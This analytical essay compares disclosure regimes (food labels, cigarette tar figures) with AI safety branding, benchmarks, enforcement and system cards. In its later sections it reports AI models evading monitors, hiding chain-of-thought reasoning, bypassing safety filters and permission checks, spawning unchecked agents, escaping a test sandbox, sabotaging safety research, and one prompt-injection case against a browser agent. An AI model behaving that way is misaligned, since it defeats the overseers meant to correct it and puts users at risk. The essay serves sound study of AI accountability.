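Food composition is easier to verify than hygiene, and Chile provides stronger evidence that a disclosure can change both what people buy and what companies sell. Since June 2016, the country has required a black label shaped like a stop sign on packaged foods that exceed limits for calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat. It tightened the limits in 2018 and again in 2019, lowering the sugar limit for solid foods from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15 and then to 10.

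Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied supermarket sales before and after the law. Sales of breakfast cereals with a warning fell by about 26% relative to cereals without one. Most of the change involved products that shoppers had wrongly believed were healthy. One would expect this if the labels were informative, because a warning should change few minds about a cereal that everyone already knows is sugary.

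Barahona and his co-authors found that manufacturers also reformulated many products, often to just below a limit. Reyes and colleagues (2020) found that the share of packaged foods and drinks exceeding at least one limit fell from 51% before the law to 44% soon afterward. Shoppers did not fully make up for this by buying more of other foods. Taillie and colleagues (2021) estimated that households bought about 10% less sugar and 3.5% fewer calories than expected from earlier trends.

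Foods cluster just below the sugar limit much as restaurants cluster at 90, but a laboratory can confirm that a reformulated cereal contains less sugar. It is less certain that the cereal is healthier, because some manufacturers replaced sugar with other sweeteners. According to Zancheta Ricardo and colleagues (2021), the share of products containing non-caloric sweeteners rose from about 38% to 44%. The same law also banned advertising the labeled foods to children and selling them in schools, so these changes cannot be attributed to the octagons alone.

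### Cigarette tar figures and "light" cigarettes

Cigarette companies also improved their published figures, but smokers' health did not improve with them. The figures gave the amount of "tar" in a cigarette's smoke, which is the particles excluding water and nicotine. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured tar in its own laboratory with a machine that took a two-second, 35-milliliter puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. In 1970 the FTC proposed to make companies print the results in their advertisements, but dropped the plan when the leading manufacturers agreed to print them voluntarily.

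Craswell treats tar figures as a probable dynamic success. Magazines published tar levels in the early 1950s and companies advertised them at the end of that decade, but buyers could not easily find them for periods in between and afterward. Average tar typically fell when the figures were available and stopped falling when they were not. Public attitudes to smoking did not reverse every few years, so this pattern is good evidence that companies responded to the figures. Green and Armstrong cite a similar fall in tar as evidence that consumers benefit when companies may advertise freely. All three treat a lower tar reading as an improvement in the cigarette, though Craswell notes that even low-tar cigarettes are dangerous.

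The average tar reading of American cigarettes fell from about 37 milligrams in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s. Part of this reduction came from a ring of tiny holes in the filter. When the testing machine drew a 35-milliliter puff, air entered through the holes and diluted the smoke. If half of each puff was air, the machine recorded roughly half the tar.

Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so unlike the machine, they take bigger or more frequent puffs when the smoke is weak. A 70-milliliter puff of half-diluted smoke delivers roughly as much tar as a 35-milliliter puff at full strength. Smokers also cover some of the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes are there. In 1983 Benowitz and colleagues measured a breakdown product of nicotine in the blood of 272 smokers and found no relationship between its level and the machine's nicotine reading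 for their brand. A National Cancer Institute review in 2001 found no convincing evidence that decades of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

Cigarette companies used machine readings of tar as a selling point, marketing cigarettes with low readings as "light" or "ultra light", words the government had never officially defined. By the late 1990s, more than 80% of cigarettes sold in the United States had readings of 15 milligrams or less. Many smokers who worried about their health switched to these brands, and some might otherwise have quit. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major companies had promoted light cigarettes as less harmful while knowing they were not.

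In November 2008 the FTC withdrew the guidance that had allowed companies to cite the machine's tar and nicotine readings, ending its approval of the test. A 2009 law then banned "light", "mild" and "low" on cigarettes from June 2010 unless the FDA approves the claim, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. Connolly and Alpert (2014) report that a year after the ban, 92% of smokers said they could easily identify their usual brand. Smokers still had the impression that some brands were safer, even without the official measure and the banned words.

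### Choosing a figure that sellers cannot easily game

The most important property of a published figure is that it still tracks the harm once sellers try to improve it. The obvious way for a cereal maker to report less sugar is to use less of it, but the cheapest way for a cigarette maker to report less tar was to change how the cigarette burned in a testing machine. Tar readings might have been a reasonable guide to exposure before manufacturers designed cigarettes around them, so a regulator choosing a figure cannot rely on past correlations alone. It also needs to ask how a seller who cares only about the number would improve it. The same question applies to AI safety benchmarks, since scores on some of them rise with a model's general capability.

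Independent measurement is a limited safeguard because an honest outsider can repeat a flawed test or scoring method without correcting it. The FTC's own laboratory measured tar for twenty years, and public inspectors graded restaurants, but the tar test and the restaurant scoring were themselves flawed. Independence helps more when the measure is sound but sellers run the test themselves. Carmakers do most of the testing behind official American fuel economy ratings, and the Environmental Protection Agency checks a sample. In 2012 its checks led Hyundai and Kia to admit that they had overstated the ratings of about 900,000 cars.

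A figure must also be simple enough to use. Chilean packages listed sugar content on the back before 2016, but the octagon on the front is much easier to notice. But a pass-or-fail label gives a manufacturer no reason to cut sugar further once a product is below the limit, and little reason to start if the product is far above it. Tightening the limits in stages, as Chile did, renews the incentive to improve products that had already passed.

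Simple figures also make good advertising, particularly when they differ between brands. Craswell observes that several cigarette companies advertised their tar readings, but none advertised the Surgeon General's warning, which was the same on every package. He regards such advertising as a sign that a disclosure works, because companies rarely pay to publicize information that buyers ignore. The advertising does show that buyers care about the figure, but it also gives sellers more reason to find the cheapest way of improving it. When companies start to advertise a figure, a regulator should therefore check whether it still tracks the harm.

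## Responsible-AI branding and when such claims can be believed

"Responsible AI" is an unregulated claim, like "natural" on food, and a developer can apply it to a model, a policy or the whole firm. It comes with no number to check, whereas anyone with the right machine could check the tar reading in a cigarette advertisement.

### Forms of branding

The easiest form of responsible-AI branding is a list of principles. Google published one in June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The list ruled out building AI for weapons. Google and other companies also set up ethics boards. Google announced an outside board in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, after employees protested against one of its members. Axon, which makes Tasers, kept its board for several years, but nine members resigned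 in June 2022 when the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones over the board's objections.

Seals and certificates involve an outside assessor. The engineers' association IEEE runs a certification program for the ethics of AI systems, and researchers have tested several designs for a "trustworthy AI" seal. The best-known certificate for companies, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and covers a management system, meaning the procedures a firm uses to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct faults. An auditor paid by the firm checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them. Like the organic standard, ISO 42001 governs a process, so it sets no limit on how often a model may deceive its users. The firm also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. A certificate is some evidence of orderly management, but a firm with lax goals could also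 get one if it kept good records.

A company can also make safety its identity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls itself an AI safety and research company, and Safe Superintelligence put the claim in its name. This can attract employees who care about safety and may leave if the company changes course. It can also create a halo effect, where people who trust the company assume its new products are safe.

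### Ethics washing and safety washing

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics because it looked easier than law. He proposed ways to recognize a serious commitment, such as independent oversight and a stable set of standards. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In 2019 he complained that the group's final guidelines dropped the term.

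In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) accepts that ethics washing is on the rise but warns against treating all talk of ethics as a trick. Bietti argues that moral philosophy is a way to examine policies, including proposals for regulation, and that companies' misuse of it is no reason to give it up.

A published principle gives critics and employees a standard to hold a firm to. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. Google also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have given up less than the contract's full value. Axon paused its drone project after board members resigned. The commitments had some effect at both companies, but employees or board members had first shown that they would protest or quit.

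"Safety washing" is the same charge applied to claims about safety. Adam Scholl used the term in a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave it a narrower, testable definition: presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues combined 12 general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then measured the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability in this way,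 but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, did not. More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the user's preferred answer. The correlation between capability and the sycophancy benchmark was −0.67, with higher benchmark scores meaning safer behavior.

Those models are now old, but newer research has found a similar confusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same kind. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. The results were consistent for models released before and after October 2024.

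One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A question might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then ask which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

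How closely safety scores track general capability depends on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last at recognizing harmless behavior in records of other agents' work, getting only 4% of those cases right. A company that wants to look safe therefore has some choice about which result to publish. AgentHarm also gives a model a good score for failing at a harmful task, so weak models can look safe.

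The headline score on the second benchmark, R-Judge, is also flawed, because a program that answers "unsafe" to every question scores 0.69 out of 1, which beats five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues could score.

A score that rises with capability can still be useful. TruthfulQA, for example, can show whether a model repeats misconceptions, whatever caused its score to improve. But a higher score is poor evidence of a company's priorities, because a careless developer could get the same improvement by training a larger model.

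### What the developers of AI agents disclose

Companies can also publish principles without any test results. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this among widely used AI agents. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, worked on general tasks with little supervision, and were popular or came from a major developer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent from public sources, without running tests of their own, and a second person checked every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

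According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents studied had frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Documentation for half of the 30 agents referred to a safety framework, yet the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, who led the work, called the contrast between what developers publish about safety and about capabilities "a weaker form of safety washing".

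The contrast in test results is smaller than this suggests, since only nine of the 30 agents had published capability benchmarks and five had published internal safety results. The Index also records only what developers had published by the end of 2025, and they may have tested more.

Most of these agents run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies publish safety evaluations of their models, but an agent has risks that its model does not have alone. In 2025 security researchers showed that text hidden in a web page could give commands to Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent that can act on its user's behalf. Tests of the model in conversation would not show how Comet handles such a page. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing, although it was among the most autonomous agents in the Index.

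### How users respond to labels

A "trustworthy AI" label can raise trust even in a fictional system. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine applying for a job through one called MyJob, which decides who gets an interview. Some participants also saw the label and read an explanation of what it meant. Among 128 people recruited through social media, the label raised the stated intention to use such a system by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, a label that listed seven principles, such as fairness, raised trust more than a plain one.

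The third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the label raised their intention to use the system by about half a point. The effect was not significantly different for a music recommender, where a bad result matters much less. People who had seen a labeled system also trusted an unlabeled one less. This resembles the penalty for a missing label in Harbaugh and colleagues' model, but the experiment told participants that the second system had no certificate, and a real company would be unlikely to advertise that.

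Other experiments found smaller effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. That exception may explain part of the difference, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants in the third experiment that a panel of experts had checked the labeled system. Another possible explanation is a "trust tipping point", which two papers define differently. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) uses the term to mean that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) uses it to mean that labels raise trust up to a threshold and have no further effect above it. The idea will be hard to test until researchers agree on a definition.

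Wording alone may also change people's impressions of a technology more than their judgments of specific situations. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how they judged specific situations, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent.

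Warnings have a similar limit, because people can come to think less of an AI system and still follow its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels with no label in an experiment with 2,610 people. Telling people that the AI was sycophantic, or what effects this could have, slightly lowered their trust in it and their wish to use it again. The labels had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them.

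Specific figures seem to help more. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let participants make a series of decisions themselves or hand each one to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided most of the poor ones. This improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But when they could also see the quality of each system's data, and so had all the relevant facts, they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have.

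### When the law makes a false claim costly

Making false claims about AI is known as AI washing, and American law punishes some of it. Securities law covers statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against claims likely to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices. The cases below include the first settlements and some over claims more closely related to safety.

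| Date | Who acted | Claim at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Delphia, an investment adviser, used AI to learn from its clients' data | $225,000 penalty |
| March 2024 | SEC | Global Predictions was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 penalty |
| September 2024 | Texas attorney general | Pieces Technologies' hospital software made severe errors less than once in 100,000 outputs | Settlement without a fine |
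| September 2024 | FTC | DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" could do a lawyer's work | $193,000 payment |
| December 2024 | FTC | IntelliVision's face recognition had no racial or gender bias | Ban on unsupported claims, no fine |
| April 2025 | SEC and federal prosecutors | Nate's shopping app completed purchases with AI, when people did most of the work | Fraud charges against the founder |

Enforcement continued after the change of administration in 2025, but regulators became more selective. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. That case concerned what customers might do with the tool, so the decision did not make it safer for a company to lie about its own product.

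Every claim in the table was specific enough for investigators to check. They could ask whether Delphia had the technology it described, or whether IntelliVision had evidence that its software was unbiased. A claim like "We develop AI responsibly" is much harder to disprove, and American courts often treat such statements as puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise safety claims, which would tell readers more but carry more legal risk.

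Small penalties also do little to separate honest firms from dishonest ones. If a company thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying what Delphia paid, the expected cost of the false claim is $22,500, less than the profit from a few large clients. The Nate case is a stronger deterrent because the founder, who raised more than $42 million from investors, could go to prison.

Regulators also have to find the false claim first. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI companies may be tempted to overstate their commitment to responsible AI, and that outsiders have limited access to the systems they would need to check. Companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify restricting access.

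### Two costly acts in 2026

When outsiders can't check a claim, they can look for a costly signal in what a company gives up for it.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any limits. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can force defense contractors to stop using its products in Pentagon work. Anthropic risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

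*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

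The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic valued those two limits, because dropping them would have avoided the conflict. But the refusal also brought benefits, as Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days. A company that didn't care about the limits might have refused for the publicity. Suppose that 60% of companies that cared about the limits would refuse, but only 10% of the others. A refusal would then multiply the odds that a company cared by a factor of six. If the hope of publicity raised the 10% to 30%, the odds would only double. The threat of the designation makes a factor of six more plausible than a factor of two, since few companies would expect good publicity to make up for the designation.

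Anthropic's refusal was about what customers may do with Claude, so it is not evidence that Claude behaves safely. One of the company's own reasons for opposing fully autonomous weapons was that current AI models are not reliable enough to control them.

OpenAI took a costly step in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

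A developer that gives up a release loses sales and gives its competitors time. OpenAI's decision suggests that its tests can stop a product, which a published policy can't show by itself. The decision is weaker evidence of priorities than Anthropic's refusal, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

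OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 doesn't prove that its next model is safe. OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard, and a model can pass because it behaves well or because the tests miss its bad behavior. The decision would be stronger evidence if outsiders could see how close GPT-6.1 came to passing and what OpenAI changed before the next release.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has noted that several developers have dropped their limits on military use. OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use, but that November the company made an exception for American national security agencies. In February 2025 Google deleted its pledge, made after the Maven protests, not to build AI for weapons.

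These reversals don't prove that the companies were insincere or that their models became less safe. Some people think democracies need AI for their defense, and a company may honestly come to agree. But a ban on military use costs a developer little when it has no military customers to turn away, so careful and careless developers can both publish one. Anthropic's limits became more informative when the Pentagon made them expensive to keep.

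## What model cards and system cards tell their readers

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed the model card to give customers and regulators results to examine, which principles and slogans do not provide. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* describes a short document with nine sections, beginning with basic details and intended use and ending with ethical considerations and caveats.

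Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people. Suppose a program that reads faces is right 98% of the time for younger people and 68% of the time for older ones. If nine in ten test photographs show younger people, its overall accuracy is 95%, and a buyer who sees only that figure won't learn that the program is much less accurate for older people. One of the paper's two sample cards, for a program that detects smiles, listed errors by age and sex and showed that the program often classed older men as smiling when they were not.

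Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, adopted the model card format, but developers filled in some parts more fully than others. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. All ten covered the quality of the model's data, training or results, but none explained how the developer protected the model from outside attack. Developers also tended to neglect fairness and users' autonomy. The sample is small, but half the cards came from a list that earlier studies had praised, so typical cards may be worse.

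### From model cards to system cards

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents and credits the card OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 with helping to establish the system card, which covers a whole product. In that card, OpenAI described dangerous behavior that it and outside experts had found and the measures it had taken, and warned that some of them could fail. In later cards, developers tied their results to the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, so it added stronger protections and explained the decision in the card.

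Mitchell's model card was meant to help a buyer decide whether a model suited a particular job. A system card also defends the developer's decision to release the model, so the developer has an interest in what it concludes.

Cards have also become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because the Claude 3.5 document was an addendum to a longer card for Claude 3. But the cards published in between also grew longer. Samadi gives 124 pages for Claude 4 in May 2025, dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives 150 in November 2025, and *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) gives 212 in February 2026.

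Some of the growth is easy to justify, since a model that can operate a computer for hours needs tests that a chatbot did not. But Samadi objects that length can itself make a document harder to understand. A good document lets an outsider follow the argument from a measured behavior to a threshold, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Google split this argument across several documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Its short model card reported that the model had not reached any critical capability level, but readers needed a separate report to learn how those levels were defined and why Google reached that conclusion.

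### Inside a card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, shows how far the form has moved from the 2019 template. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users. The card begins with a four-page summary. The table lists the main parts that follow, with one result from the summary for each.

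| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic examined | A result in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research, danger from the model's own behavior | The model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of safeguards | The strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released |
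| Harmful requests | 18 | Replies on dangerous topics, child safety, mental health, bias | Undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than from recent Claude models |
| Safety as an agent | 13 | Misuse of agents, resistance to commands hidden in web pages or files | Anthropic's most robust model on one outside test of hidden commands |
| Alignment | 49 | Whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, honesty, ability to evade monitoring | Less honest under pressure than recent Claude models |
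| Model welfare | 27 | Signs of preferences or distress, in case the model has interests that matter morally | Broadly similar to earlier models |
| Capabilities | 40 | Coding, science, office work, languages | Better than its predecessors on most tests |

Anthropic devotes more pages to alignment than to what the model can do for customers. It describes the training data in less than a page, as a mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated. A writer could not tell from that description whether Anthropic used a particular book.

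Some results depend heavily on interpretation. In one test, a version of the model without safeguards ran a simulated influence campaign, and its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models, and because its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sensible, but they would apply equally to a low score. The judgment would be easier to trust if Anthropic had said before the test which scores it would accept as evidence.

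Other figures need context. Through internal monitoring, Anthropic found the model getting around safety filters or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with those checks turned off. According to the summary, this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That is rare, but it could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, and the summary doesn't give the total number monitored.

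Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, some of them to help meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also included work by outsiders such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For the card of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own findings, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

### The intended reader

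Reading 200 pages would take about four hours, assuming 300 words a page and 250 words a minute, and few people will do that before using a chatbot. Samadi lists regulators, software developers, researchers, journalists and the general public as audiences for these documents, but they need different things. A hospital wants to know how often the model makes mistakes with patients like its own. A regulator may care more about weapons, and a researcher needs enough detail about a test to repeat it. Mitchell's short form was mainly for people choosing a model for a task, whereas a current card seems best suited to AI safety specialists.

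Companies write shorter documents for everyone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the next version, opens with what the model did for testers, such as designing three working electronic devices and solving two problems in black hole physics. Its safety section comes after those on performance and science.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a companion to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, is closer to what a general reader needs. Most of its seven points describe improvements, but the fifth is that the model has become harder to monitor. Developers often look for bad behavior by having another program read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than its predecessor could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

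Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* led with the finding that the model can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. The disclosure reached people who would never open the card, but without the qualification that OpenAI's evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

A summary can also be inconsistent with the document it summarizes. The first version of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 rated the alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic (2026) changed the summary to "very low" on June 25 and recorded the correction in a list at the front. The error made the risk sound larger, so it hardly suggests a sales motive. But anyone who read only the summary got the wrong rating, and without the list, readers of the corrected card would not have known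 that the rating had changed.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products depend on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company earns a point for each item it discloses adequately, such as the sources of its training data or the computing power it used. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

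The lower average is not directly comparable with the earlier one. The researchers rewrote the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and how people use their models. They also scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 every company had submitted a report, but this time the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic. Companies that prepare their own reports usually score higher.

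Still, the newcomers can't account for the whole decline, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost between 2 and 37 points. Changes in the indicators explain an unknown part of those losses. The best evidence that companies became less open is the information they stopped publishing. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but didn't in 2025.

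The index itself contributed a lot to the earlier rise, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. When the researchers asked companies to submit reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Public scoring can therefore lead companies to publish more, but higher scores don't show that the models improved. A company could score 95 with an unsafe model if it described the model fully.

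Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank near the bottom but have little to gain from one near the top. Unraveling depends on pressure from buyers. If hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because its maker scored 70 rather than 40, companies that have avoided the bottom ranks no longer face that pressure to disclose more.

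The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, fit this explanation because they sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documentation before signing a contract. But large developers may also have more to lose by being open. Competitors could copy their training methods, and authors could use a list of data sources in court. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Five companies are too few to tell whether they stay in the middle because openness brings them little benefit or because it carries too much risk.

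Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and what happens after release, including how people use the models and what effects this has. They published many test results but often too little about their testing methods. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

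### One subject under 97 headings

Documents are also harder to compare when every developer organizes them differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation information under 52, and even licenses under eight. Most of the cards came from outside the largest companies, so the count doesn't mean that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differ this much from each other. A person can usually see that "Intended use" and "How to use" contain similar information, so the variety mainly hinders researchers who want to compare hundreds of models with a program.

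Gaps in the content matter more. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. Mamirov and colleagues then had three language models score the documentation of 50 models, giving extra weight to safety. Deceptive behavior was worth up to four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available. Some of the missing tests would make little sense, though, because the sample included vision models, and deception is barely relevant to a program that labels photographs.

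xAI, which tied for last place in the Transparency Index, was among the best in this scoring, with about 80%. The two projects were measuring different things. A third of the Transparency Index concerns the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, while Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluation and critical risks. They also searched for public documents of any kind and relied on language models to judge them. A company could truthfully advertise either score as a measure of its transparency. As with ecolabels, a buyer who doesn't know the standard learns little from the mark.

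### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

Completeness scores don't measure whether readers can check what a company has published. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's private testing software or methods, others on very large computing budgets or on settings that the company doesn't offer to customers. When Simula published, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat any of the tests, because the company had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control order.

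A result that nobody can repeat is still some evidence if the company has a reputation to protect and staff who might expose a false figure. But the reader then has to trust the developer, and disclosure is supposed to reduce the need for that trust. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than they did about competing models and about contamination (training data that contained test material). It also noted that Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

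Simula's more serious criticism is that Anthropic disclosed Mythos 5's regressions quietly, under a reassuring headline. The card included tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting hidden commands and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

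Readers need the starting rate to judge a sevenfold increase. Increases from 1% to 7% and from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but they would justify very different levels of concern. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so it has a little of the fault Simula finds in the card.

The criticism also applies less well to Anthropic's card of September 2026. Its summary reports that the new model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, was less honest under pressure than recent models and might be harder to monitor. It also says that Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It is unclear whether Anthropic was responding to its critics, but someone who read only the summary would have learned about the main problems.

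Simula also objected to a safeguard in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notice to users. Affected users might have concluded that the model was bad at those tasks. A message shown when the safeguard operates would inform them better than a sentence deep in a system card.

### Findings that a brochure would omit

System cards contain so much that could drive customers away that they are hard to dismiss as advertising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, states that the model, when tested as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of all the models evaluated. For these tests, Anthropic had turned off the additional safeguards it uses in its products, so the result doesn't describe what a customer would encounter. But a company writing only to impress buyers would have left the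 result out. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that during outside testing the model had exploited a flaw to read files beyond its isolated test environment.

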